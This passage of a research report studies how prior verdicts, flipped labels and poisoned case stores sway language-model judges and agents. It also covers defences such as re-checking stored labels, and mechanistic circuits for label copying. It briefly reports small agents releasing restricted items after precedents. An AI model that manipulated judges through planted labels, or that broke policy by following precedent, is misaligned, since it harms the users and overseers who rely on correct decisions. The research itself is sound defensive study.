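Earlier verdicts in a model's own conversation can also influence its answers. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The history shifted the models' answers by about 5 points on average. The standardised effect was more than twice as large on questions a model had answered inconsistently without any history. Five earlier turns shifted answers as much as fifty did.

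The direction of the shift is less clear than its existence. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", strongest after mostly negative answers. But the paper defines its score, for a history dominated by one answer, as:

bias score = P(dominant answer, with history) − P(dominant answer, without history)

The average score was −0.113 after mostly "no" answers and +0.053 after mostly "yes" answers. By the formula, "no" became 11 points less common after mostly "no" answers, and "yes" became 5 points more common after mostly "yes" answers. If so, both histories made the models more lenient. A separate test of code reviews supports this reading, because both histories raised the probability of "yes" in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B.

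If the formula is right, models answered "yes" about 6 points more often after negative histories than after positive ones, the same direction as the facts contrast. Yao and colleagues found a similar difference when DeepSeek had already decided three clear cases in the same conversation. It approved the next request 9.4 points less often after three approvals than after three denials, though the interval included zero. Each earlier turn in these experiments contained both an item and a verdict, so their effects may have partly cancelled out. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect in small agents, which became more likely to release an item that was still restricted after correctly releasing a similar one.

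When a model sees an earlier verdict on the same item it is judging, there are no facts from another case to influence it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score texts from 0 to 5. They sometimes included a low score that they said came from an earlier review but had drawn at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number seen beforehand. But on one story that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4.1 usually lowered its score from 5 to 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. It seems to have treated the text as having already failed a review, regardless of how low the earlier score was.

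The same study tested labels on real marketing messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of 219 messages correctly without an earlier label. When the researchers added a wrong label, 17 of those 167 answers (10.2%) changed to that label. An older classifier had got another 222 messages wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it didn't see the older classifier's label, and 11.3% when it did.

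These effects are much smaller than the 41.7 points in refund decisions, even though the label belonged to the same item. The messages weren't chosen for being borderline, and each came with one earlier label instead of three, so the figures don't show that a near-copy's verdict matters more than an earlier verdict on the item itself. The prompt with the earlier label also said that the item was a revision and gave an attempt number, which may have added to the effect. A warning to disregard this information removed the estimated loss of accuracy on the messages but did not reduce the shift in scores on a separate summarisation task.

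### When following precedents helps

Following past verdicts is sometimes the right policy. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this on two tasks where written rules are a poor guide: deciding which comments a Reddit community would remove, and predicting how toxic particular groups of people would find a post. For each new item, a search fetched 15 past cases. A language model judged one by one whether each case applied, and the system based its decision on the verdicts of those that did. In four of the five groups studied, this was 20.8 to 32.9 points more accurate than giving the model written guidelines.

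The procedure combines case comparison with label copying. The model compares the facts but is also given each past verdict, and the final decision must follow the verdicts of the chosen cases. This restriction mattered in a version of the experiment with human judges. In four of the groups, people who read the past cases but decided freely did not do significantly better than people who read the rules.

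Chen and Zhang treat the stored verdicts as reliable, which makes sense when a community's past decisions are the best evidence of its standards. In the refund study, the written rules have authority, and a past verdict that conflicts with them is an error. A tendency to follow precedents can therefore help in the first system and do harm in the second. Even where precedents have authority, flipping every stored verdict would flip the system's decisions if the model still chose the same cases.

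### Repairing wrong labels

If a wrong label can change new decisions, one obvious remedy is to check each retrieved case before showing it to the model. Yao and colleagues built a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies and flipped up to half of the labels. A keyword search fetched three cases for each of 34 borderline requests. Before these cases went to DeepSeek, a checking model decided each one again from its facts alone, and its decision replaced the stored label.

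The remedy missed the researchers' preset target, which was to cut the influence of the displayed labels by at least 70% when a quarter of the store was wrong. Four versions of the check cut it by an estimated 31 to 50%, and each reduction could have been due to chance. The measured influence also includes the effect of the checker's mistakes, which can mislead the model as stored errors do.

An analysis the researchers added to the original plan gives a better result. It compares each decision with the one DeepSeek made when shown correct labels, and counts a change as positive if it is toward the flipped labels. The table gives the average change in points when a quarter of the labels were flipped, either at random or on the cases that the search ranked highest.

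| What DeepSeek saw with the request | Random flips | Flips on top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Cases without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Cases with labels checked one by one by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Cases with labels checked one by one by Haiku | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

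The last row is above zero even though no flipped label could reach the model, because removing a correct DENY can raise approvals just as changing it to APPROVE can. The measure therefore counts some of the effect of losing correct labels as the effect of wrong ones. Allowing for this, separate checks appear to remove most of the damage. Telling DeepSeek to decide the past cases again while their stored labels remained in view gave almost no protection against errors in the top-ranked cases.

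Checking has a drawback even when the stored labels are all correct, because it changes more decisions than repetition alone does. Repeating a decision with the same correct labels gave a different answer 14.7% of the time, while decisions made after a check differed 21.6 to 30.4% of the time. DeepSeek also had an advantage as a checker, because the researchers had used its verdicts to confirm the labels of 288 of the 468 cases. It could easily do worse on records that people had decided.

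Another option is to check decisions before storing them. Xiong and colleagues studied agents in which a language model judged which outputs were good enough to keep. With this check, the hospital-records agent scored 31.4%, up from 13.0% when it kept everything. The driving agent's success rate rose from 32.5% to 37.0%, but stayed below the 40.5% it achieved with a small, fixed set of correct records.

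## What happens inside a model that follows a flipped label?

Copying labels and learning a reversed rule can produce the same answers, so researchers have looked inside models to see how a flipped label leads to an answer. The small models they have traced most closely follow a flipped rule by copying labels from examples of the same class as the query.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer adds to these vectors, partly through attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head compares the current token with a "key" at each earlier token, then copies a "value" from the tokens whose keys match best. The final vector at the last token determines what the model writes next.

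Researchers use activation patching to test which of these parts affect the answer. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and measure how much the answer changes.

### From repeated words to repeated labels

If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that stores, at each token, the identity of the token before it. The induction head attends to a token whose stored predecessor matches the current token, and copies that token.

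Some of these heads can match patterns as well as repeat text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "July lion: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number stood for one of four patterns, such as a month followed by an animal. One induction head put about 65% of its attention on the labels of lines with the right pattern, compared with about 25% if attention had been spread evenly. When the query was a month followed by "bird", the head mainly selected the label of "April fish" over that of "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shared a word with the query. The researchers suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational because they had removed heads only from small ones.

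Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for similar heads in models that follow wrong labels. They tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 14 classification datasets, and changed every label to another class by a fixed rule, which flips the labels on two-label tasks. With 40 examples, this lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, close to half as much, which is the ratio we would expect on two-label tasks if the model copied labels.

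They then decoded the vectors at middle layers as if these were the model's final output. In GPT-J, answers were about equally accurate with correct and wrong labels until layer 13 or 14, where the two accuracies diverged on nearly every dataset. With wrong labels, removing everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those late layers worked almost as well.

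The researchers used a toy task to help find the attention heads that copy wrong labels. In one prompt, the examples "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" all had the label "sport". When the query was "beet", certain heads in late layers attended to those labels and made "sport" more likely. Removing the five strongest of these heads from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and wrong labels across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect.

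Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model reaches the right answer partway through its layers and then replaces it with a false one. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports the same sequence in Pythia and Llama models. But cutting off GPT-J's late layers recovered only a little over a third of its lost accuracy, and doing the same in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX raised accuracy by less than a point. When A and B replaced the words Positive and Negative, the middle layers did no better than chance. The middle layers therefore probably hold the model's prior, which depends on the ordinary meanings of the label words.

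Late heads can also copy a wrong answer when there is no prior to override. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models tasks they could not do without examples, such as inferring which arithmetic operation the examples used. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and it still lowered accuracy when seven others were correct. Of the Qwen3-4B answers that it changed from right to wrong, 81% used the operation from the wrong example. Some would match by chance, since there are few common operations, but a learner that weighed all the examples equally should have resisted a single mistake.

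Ordinary induction heads may contribute less to choosing the label than these results suggest. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) scored heads on how strongly they promoted the whole set of possible labels and how strongly they favoured the correct one. The top tenth of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% for promoting the set but only around the top 50% for favouring the correct label. These heads seem mainly to make the model answer with one of the labels in the prompt, and other heads have to determine which one.

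### A lookup by class

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, trace how a model makes that choice. They studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A typical prompt labels a complaint about cold soup "bar" and a remark about a gorgeous evening "foo", then asks for the label of a new complaint. In Qwen, the process has five parts:

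1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence (here, pleasant or unpleasant) into the vector of the label that follows it. The label's vector then holds both the label and the class of its example.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads compute the class of the query.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety heads compare the query's class with the class stored at each label, and copy the labels that match.
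4. A signal that some label has appeared more than once opens this lookup. Without it, many of the ninety heads put most of their attention on the start of the prompt and copy no label.
5. About two dozen heads work against the most recent label, which the lookup would otherwise favour.

Because of the fourth step, the number of examples can matter a lot. The model retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. A label flip might therefore have little effect in a very short prompt because the model rarely looks up a label. This varies between models, though. When no label was repeated, Qwen still gave one of the labels on 10% of prompts and Llama on 67%.

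To measure the effect of each part, Gao and Gao use the margin between the two labels:

margin = ln(probability of the correct label / probability of the other label)

The margin is measured in nats, and a margin of 2 means the correct label is about seven times as probable as the other. Removing the attention heads that suppress the latest label raised Qwen's margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

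Two experiments separate the stored label from the stored class. In the label exchange, the researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. In the sentence swap, they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with one of the other class, so that "foo" might follow a complaint. In both experiments, they then took either the keys or the values at the label tokens of the altered prompt and patched them into the original. The table gives the change in Qwen's margin, in nats, after patching the eight most selective heads in the lookup. A negative number means the answer moved towards the other label.

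| Change to the prompt | Patching the values, which the heads copy | Patching the keys, which the heads match |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged everywhere | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced with one of the other class | +0.10 | −0.55 |

Exchanging the labels changes what the heads copy, while changing a sentence changes what they match. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, which could be chance, so the match seems to depend on the class rather than the particular sentence.

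These eight heads account for only 30% of the label exchange's full effect and 19% of the sentence swap's, so many other heads also contribute. Patching the values for all the heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the label exchange's effect. In another test, Gao and Gao kept the outputs of 79 heads they had identified and replaced those of all the others at the end of the prompt. This preserved about 60% of the margin, far more than keeping a random set of similar size. The result supports their account of the lookup, but it doesn't test how the model stores the classes, because the model processed the rest of the prompt as normal.

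### Examples against word meaning

To set the examples against the prior, Gao and Gao also ran prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", once with the ordinary labels and once with the two exchanged. Each time they scored the answer that the examples implied, then split the result into two parts:

R = (margin with ordinary labels + margin with flipped labels) / 2

P = (margin with ordinary labels − margin with flipped labels) / 2

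R is the part of the answer that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meanings of the words. The margin is R + P with ordinary labels, where both parts support the same label, and R − P with flipped labels, where they conflict. The next table gives the averages for four Qwen3 base models, in nats. The last row sums the increases in P when the researchers removed, one at a time, the heads that lower P.

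| | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with flipped labels | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| R, following the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, following word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Restraint on word meaning | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |

Larger models in this family have stronger priors, since P more than doubles between the smallest model and the largest. But R grows faster, so the larger models follow flipped labels more readily, as Wei and Zhou found. The examples and the words influence the smallest model's output about equally, while the examples have more influence in the largest.

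The model favours the flipped answer only weakly. Its margin of 1.05 nats corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1, compared with about 850 to 1 for its answers with ordinary labels. A model's answers mostly reverse once R exceeds P, but it can be equally certain under both labellings only if P is zero. This fits the lasting uncertainty that Kossen and colleagues found.

The smallest model already has the lookup, the signal that opens it and the heads that restrain it, so the change with size comes from the balance between these parts. Gao and Gao single out the restraint on word meaning as the quantity that rises with the flipped-label margin. This is weak evidence that the restraint causes the margin to rise, because there are only four models, the summed effect of the heads that copy matching labels also rises with each increase in size, and the researchers tested 640 heads in each of the two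 larger models but only 288 in each of the smaller ones.

Instruction training strengthened both parts in Qwen3-4B, the only model compared. R rose from 2.87 to 7.30 and P from 2.52 to 6.75, so the balance hardly changed. In Wei and Zhou's PaLM models, however, the prior gained more.

### What the match is based on

Swapping "foo" and "bar" flips the labels. In these models, the swap changes what the heads copy but not how the model matches examples, so the model follows the reversed rule the same way it followed the original. Gao and Gao found no step that looked like fitting a rule. But a model that copies only from examples of the right class will give the same answers as one that has learned the rule. For such a model, it is more useful to ask what the matching is based on than whether the model copies or follows a rule.

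If the heads match the kettle returned after 60 days to other cases by product, they will copy the other kettle's verdict, APPROVE. If they match it by lateness, they will copy the toaster's verdict, DENY, which is correct. Flipping the verdicts would reverse the answer either way, so a label flip can't show which feature the model used.

Gao and Gao's experiments also don't show how a model chooses between features, because the two classes in their main prompts differed in only one respect, such as topic or sentiment. Deciding a refund case mostly means finding the feature that matters.

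The match can only use distinctions that the model already represents. Gao and Gao tried classes based on the third letter of a word or on whether a count was odd or even. The models did not encode these in a form that the lookup could use, and never learned to label them, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. When the researchers wrote the missing class into the model's vectors by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. For refunds, this suggests that a model can't retrieve verdicts based on whether a request is past the deadline unless it represents that as a feature of the request, even if the store contains many good cases.

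A model can match examples on something quite abstract, such as which word in a pattern repeats. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used patterns of three arbitrary words in which the last word repeated either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Gemma 2-2B completed the ABA pattern correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. When Wessel patched activity from a ten-example prompt into a prompt with no examples, accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 56%. Given the same two words, the model produced either completion, depending on which pattern the patched activity came from.

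In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that carry the pattern worked about as well when the two prompts shared no words, so those heads carry a relation between positions. The last step still copies a word from the prompt. One process can therefore include both matching an abstract pattern and copying an answer, though the patterns here are far simpler than a comparison between two refund requests.

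A model can also copy abstract content. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two largely separate sets of copying heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token-level heads copy text one token at a time, while concept-level heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy its meaning as a unit.

Removing the token-level heads from Llama-2-7B left it unable to copy nonsense text, but it could still translate lists of words. When asked to repeat a sentence, the model paraphrased instead. Removing the concept-level heads made it worse at translation and synonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. The separation was less clear in Pythia.

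These experiments were about words and sentences, not the labels of examples. If labels work the same way, a model could copy a label's meaning without repeating its wording, for instance by answering "refund granted" after seeing APPROVE. Checking only for repeated label words would then miss some copying. Replacing label words with synonyms, as Lyu and colleagues did, might reduce copying without preventing it.

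### An alternative to copying

A transformer can also use examples to identify a rule it has already stored. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer networks on sequences from Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities, and the network had to predict the next state.

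Some networks developed an induction head, which found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged what had followed them. This worked even for chains that were not in the training data. Other networks averaged information from the whole sequence into one vector, which identified the training chain that had produced the sequence. They then predicted the next state from that chain's probabilities, which were stored in their weights. When the researchers patched this vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network's predictions matched the first chain's probabilities.

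The number of chains in the training data largely determined which method a network used. Networks memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94. When there were more, they first developed an induction head, and many later switched to memorising. The researchers estimate that a network trained on more than roughly 7,000 chains would keep the induction head permanently.

If a language model's training included both ordinary and reversed labelling, it might handle a flip in the second way, by recognising the reversed rule from the examples and applying it without copying any label. The invented learner described earlier, which weighed the usual rule against its reverse, works like this. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) offers some evidence that language models keep general information about a task separate from particular answers. Across nine models, patching could transfer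 the type of task, such as naming a person's sport, without transferring the pairing of a particular name with a particular sport, and vice versa. But neither result shows a language model choosing between a stored rule and its reverse.

### From short prompts to real decisions

Gao and Gao's account covers short sentences with one-word labels, mostly in two classes, and prompts with at most twelve examples. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters. A formula for how strongly each head attends to matching labels fitted well with twelve examples, but with eighteen its median error was about twice the limit they had set in advance. Frontier models of 2026 may work differently, and nobody has traced a circuit like this one through a decision based on several paragraphs of facts and a written policy.

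In Yao and colleagues' refund study, the facts of past cases changed DeepSeek's decisions even when the verdicts were left out. A label lookup also cannot explain this result, so some other process must have been involved.

Each of these studies traces how a model computes a single next word. A model that writes out its reasoning runs the whole network again for every token, and its attention heads can use the sentences it has already written as well as the examples. It might copy a label early and then argue for it, or work through the facts and reject the label. Researchers can't predict which it will do from a circuit traced in a one-word answer.

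## Which artefacts can create a fall in accuracy or hide one?

Flipped labels can lower a model's accuracy for reasons largely unrelated to how it uses past cases. A model can also follow the flipped labels with almost no change in accuracy. Most of these artefacts come from the experimenter's choice of examples, queries or scoring rule, and most are fairly easy to check for.

### When every example has the same label

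Retrieved examples often share the same label. In Narnoli and Surdeanu's test on news topics, all ten retrieved examples had the same label for 49% of the queries, and all thirty did for 24%. On the two datasets where this was least common, all ten had the same label for about 5% of queries. Flipping the labels in such a prompt gives every example the same wrong label.

Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* shows how giving every example the same label can affect accuracy by itself. Six base models were given eight short, labelled descriptions of animals and had to classify a ninth as describing a dog or a cat. The table gives their accuracy on descriptions of dogs.

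| Model | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

These scores leave out descriptions of cats. A program that always answered "cat" would score 0% on dogs, 100% on cats and 50% overall, so the collapse means the models gave nearly everything the same answer. Several models also scored close to chance when the labels were balanced, and their accuracy varied widely between sets of examples. The fall is clearest for Qwen3-8B.

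Qwen3-8B classified 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. The position of the one different label may explain much of this drop. In another test, one correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, but made no difference when it came first. If Qwen3-8B is also this sensitive to position, its 42% may be an average of prompts that nearly always worked and prompts that nearly always failed, depending on where the different label appeared. Liu suggests instead that the model crossed a threshold, but the other models declined more smoothly.

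Liu also replaced the labels with nonsense. When all eight were "foo", four models gave "foo" more than 92% of the probability. When the labels were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", those five words together got 42–67%, and "dog" got less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of possible answers, but a sensible learner would also expect a nonsense answer after eight nonsense labels. Labels that were real words restricted the answers less. In a version with four animals, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still answered "dog" for 44% and 46% of the dogs when no example had that label.

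To find where in the model the labels have their effect, Liu patched activations from a prompt with balanced labels into one where every label was "cat". In Pythia-1B, patching the attention outputs of three of the sixteen layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, compared with 0.44 with balanced labels. By the paper's measure, this closed 98% of the gap, while the average for all possible sets of three layers was 18%. In Llama-3.2-1B, it took five layers to close 89%. Removing the Pythia heads that most promoted the repeated label did not weaken the effect, and it made the model worse with balanced labels. The model seems to use those heads for labels in general, so the experiment is not evidence of a separate fault that only unanimous examples trigger.

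One could reasonably object to calling this a failure, because eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always the same, as Liu acknowledges. Following unanimous labels also usually helps when the search is good, as it did on two of Mishra and colleagues' datasets. *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that examples with matching labels improve accuracy, and attributes the gain to better inference rather than copying.

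When all the examples in a label-flipping prompt carry the same label, the test can't show whether the model is reversing the rule or always giving that label. Suppose three past cases deserved approval and the experimenter marks them all DENY. For a new request that also deserves approval, a model that reverses the usual verdict and a model that always denies will both answer DENY. With the same three cases and a request that deserves denial, the first model will answer APPROVE and the second DENY. It also helps to report results separately for prompts with a single label and prompts with mixed labels.

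Models sometimes give a different answer from the label all their examples share, particularly if they have had instruction training. When all ten examples had the same label, GPT-4o-mini gave that label for 99.4% of Narnoli and Surdeanu's news stories but only 69% of the posts in a test of offensive language. Liu found that a chat format cut the gap between balanced and unanimous labels to 18 points in one Llama model. Yao and colleagues also ran a control with borrowed cases that carried the same three labels, which rules out unanimity as the main cause of their label effect.

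### The commonest label and the latest one

A flip also changes which label is most common and which comes last. Suppose that 70 out of 100 refund requests deserve approval and that every prompt ends with an approved case. A model that always repeats the last label scores 70% before the flip and 30% after it. Its accuracy falls by 40 points even though it uses neither the content of the past cases nor the request. There would be no fall if the two verdicts were equally common among the requests.

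These biases can be strong. Zhao and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93% just by reordering four film reviews. Newer models still show some of this bias. *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical questions with images, reports accuracy up to 71 points higher when the last example had the same answer as the query than when an earlier one did. The most common label may matter less than it used to, according to recent work that *BiasICL* (2025) cites.

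The simplest precaution is to use equal numbers of each label, among both the examples and the queries, and to run each prompt with its examples in several orders. But retrieved examples are rarely balanced, and balancing them means leaving out some of the closest cases.

Calibration instead measures the bias and corrects for it. Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with "N/A", which ought to favour neither label. After two example reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. The correction divides the model's probability for each label by this baseline:

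corrected score = P(label | query, examples) / P(label | "N/A", examples)

A review that GPT-3 rated 58% positive and 42% negative would score 0.94 for positive and 1.10 for negative, so the model's answer would change to negative.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that "N/A" isn't a neutral input, since GPT-J leaned towards "positive" when given it. They divide label bias into three kinds, which come from the label words, the examples and the subject matter of the texts. The third kind can be severe. When given random words from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, GPT-J gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, but random English words had no such effect. Calibrating with random words from the task's own texts raised GPT-J's average score on three sets of tweets from 50.8 to 64.2 out of 100.

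In a flip test, calibration can show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from a general lean towards one label. If the fall largely disappears after calibration, the flip mostly changed which label the model favoured in general, but if it remains, the effect depends on the content of the query. *TriCalRAG* (2026) uses calibration in a similar way, to check whether known label biases explain the lopsided predictions of a system that diagnoses faults from computer logs.

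Retrieval makes bias harder to correct, because each query has its own examples and therefore its own bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that estimating the bias separately for every query can take too much computation, while ignoring the differences between prompts can make the correction worse. *Batch Calibration* (2023) estimates the bias from a model's average prediction over many queries, which takes less computation. But if half of the prompts bias the model towards APPROVE and half towards DENY, the average will look unbiased and the method will correct nothing.

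Liu also tried calibration on Pythia-1B's unanimous prompts. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and to 60% on dogs and cats, but stayed at 0% on a task about negation. Pythia scored only 56% on dogs and cats with balanced labels, so calibration recovered about as much as could be expected there, although Liu counts the missing 40 points as an effect that calibration can't remove. However, the scoring may overstate calibration's benefit, because a correction that pushed every answer to "dog" would score 100%.

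### Flips that a model only half follows

Accuracy near 50% after a flip can mean that the model is guessing, or that the effects of the examples and the label words' meanings cancel out, as they nearly did in Gao and Gao's models. Testing with arbitrary labels distinguishes the two cases. With "foo" and "bar", Qwen3-4B favoured the right label by about 6 to 1, so it could learn from the examples.

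With three or more labels, an experimenter can also check whether the wrong answers are the ones the model would give if it followed the flipped labels. The next table shows this check for Krishna Kumar's instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples. The first two tasks ask how one sentence relates to another, and the third asks for the topic of a news story. The last two columns are original calculations from the published scores.

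| Task | Wrong answers | Answers matching the flipped label | Share of wrong answers that match it | Share if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, three labels | 41.1% | 27.0% | 66% | 50% |
| SNLI, three labels | 46.1% | 23.8% | 52% | 50% |
| AG News, four labels | 56.1% | 20.8% | 37% | 33% |

The errors clearly favour the flipped label only on MNLI. On the other two tasks, flipping the labels lowered accuracy a lot but did little to shift answers towards the flipped label, which is more like confusion than copying or rule learning. An even spread of errors across the wrong labels is a crude baseline, because some labels are easier to mix up than others. The distribution of errors when the examples have correct labels would be a better baseline.

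That comparison matters because some answers that match neither label are unrelated to the flip. When Mishra and colleagues gave every definition in a codebook a different category name, between 32% and 65% of Mistral's answers matched neither the original name nor the reassigned one. On party platforms, the share was 58%. But Mistral also got much of that dataset wrong with the ordinary codebook, with an F1 score of only about 0.4, so attributing all 58% to the conflict would greatly exaggerate its effect.

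### Scoring

Readers can misread a change in accuracy even within a single paper if some experiments are scored against the original labels and others against the flipped ones. Wang, Tse and Zhu score answers against the correct labels in their random-label experiment, so a rise in accuracy means the model resisted the examples. In their flipped-label experiment they score against the new labels, so a rise means the model followed the examples.

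Whether accuracy appears to fall can depend on how the experimenter scores answers that aren't valid labels. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 queries right before a flip. Afterwards it gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and gives unusable answers to the other 25. Accuracy falls to 60% if the experimenter counts the unusable answers as wrong, but stays at 80% (60 out of 75) if the experimenter drops them.

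Krishna Kumar leaves queries without a usable answer out of the accuracy calculation. Without examples, the Llama model gave no usable answer for 12.9% of news stories, so its reported accuracy of 76.0% means it answered correctly for about 66% of all the stories. Part of any gain or loss from adding examples could therefore come from a change in which queries are counted.

Unusable answers are common enough to matter. Mishra and colleagues found that about 16% of Mistral's answers on party platforms were unusable when the prompt contained examples but no list of labels, and 3–4% when it also contained the codebook. In a smaller test with reassigned definitions, Gemma-7B's share reached 43.5%. The researchers also reran many of their prompts with a setting that only lets the model produce valid labels. Across 48 comparisons between prompts, no statistically significant difference changed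 direction, though six comparisons gained or lost significance. Forcing a valid label can change answers that were already valid, so it is safer to also report the unusable share for each condition.

Accuracy also misses some changes in a model's probabilities, as Kossen and colleagues found with random labels. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 in the probability of "yes", which leaves the answer unchanged. Near the cut-off between two answers, though, even a small shift in probability can change the answer. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive at the usual cut-off of 50%, but a cut-off of 68% would have made it 94% accurate, so it could already tell good reviews from bad ones. If flipping the labels shifted all its probabilities by a similar amount, many answers might change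 without affecting that ability.

Where a model's probabilities are available, the change in log odds avoids both problems:

log odds = ln(P(label) / (1 − P(label)))

The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 is a change of about −1.2 in log odds. The sign gives the direction of the change, which matters here because the experimenter knows which direction to expect from the flipped labels.

### Queries with no room to move

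How much a shift in log odds changes a model's decisions depends on the log odds before the shift. The following table, an illustration made for this report, applies the same shift of −1.2 to four requests.

| Chance of approval before | Chance after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 95% | 85% | 10 |
| 50% | 23% | 27 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 |

Even if labels have the same influence on the model, accuracy could fall by 2 points in a test of only easy requests and by 27 in a test of only borderline ones. Both figures would be correct, but neither would represent an ordinary day's requests. Yao and colleagues' large label effect, for instance, comes from borderline requests.

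Hard tasks can also hide a label effect, and may have done so in some of Min and colleagues' tests. Fei and colleagues found that GPT-J rarely did better than chance on the datasets where subject matter biased it most, whatever examples it was given. Researchers can avoid mistaking a hidden effect for resistance to wrong labels by calibrating the model first or by dropping tasks it can't do with correct labels.

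Selecting borderline queries can also make chance variation look like an effect if the experimenter uses the same answers to select the queries and to measure the change. A model may waver on a query by chance in one set of tries, and this can appear as a change when the experimenter compares those tries with another condition. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether adding irrelevant text changed a model's answers more on questions it was unsure about. The correlation between uncertainty and change was 0.66 when they measured both on the same tries, but 0.21 when they used separate tries. A similar association remained when they measured change in log odds, so unsure questions do seem to be somewhat more sensitive, and not only because their answers have more room to change.

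### Averages that hide opposite changes

The main finding of *The Illusion of Robustness* is that a model's average accuracy can stay almost still while its answers to individual questions change a great deal. The researchers put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each question got 20 tries with the made-up words and 20 without. For each one, they calculated:

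change = accuracy with the added text − accuracy without it

The average of these changes is the usual measure of robustness. To catch changes in opposite directions, they also averaged the sizes of the changes, ignoring the signs, and called this instability. If accuracy rises from 25% to 75% on one question and falls from 75% to 25% on another, the average change is zero and the instability is 50 points. A third measure is the average fall among the tenth of questions whose accuracy fell most. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points, on two benchmarks of difficult multiple-choice questions.

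| Model and benchmark | Average change | Instability | Fall in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

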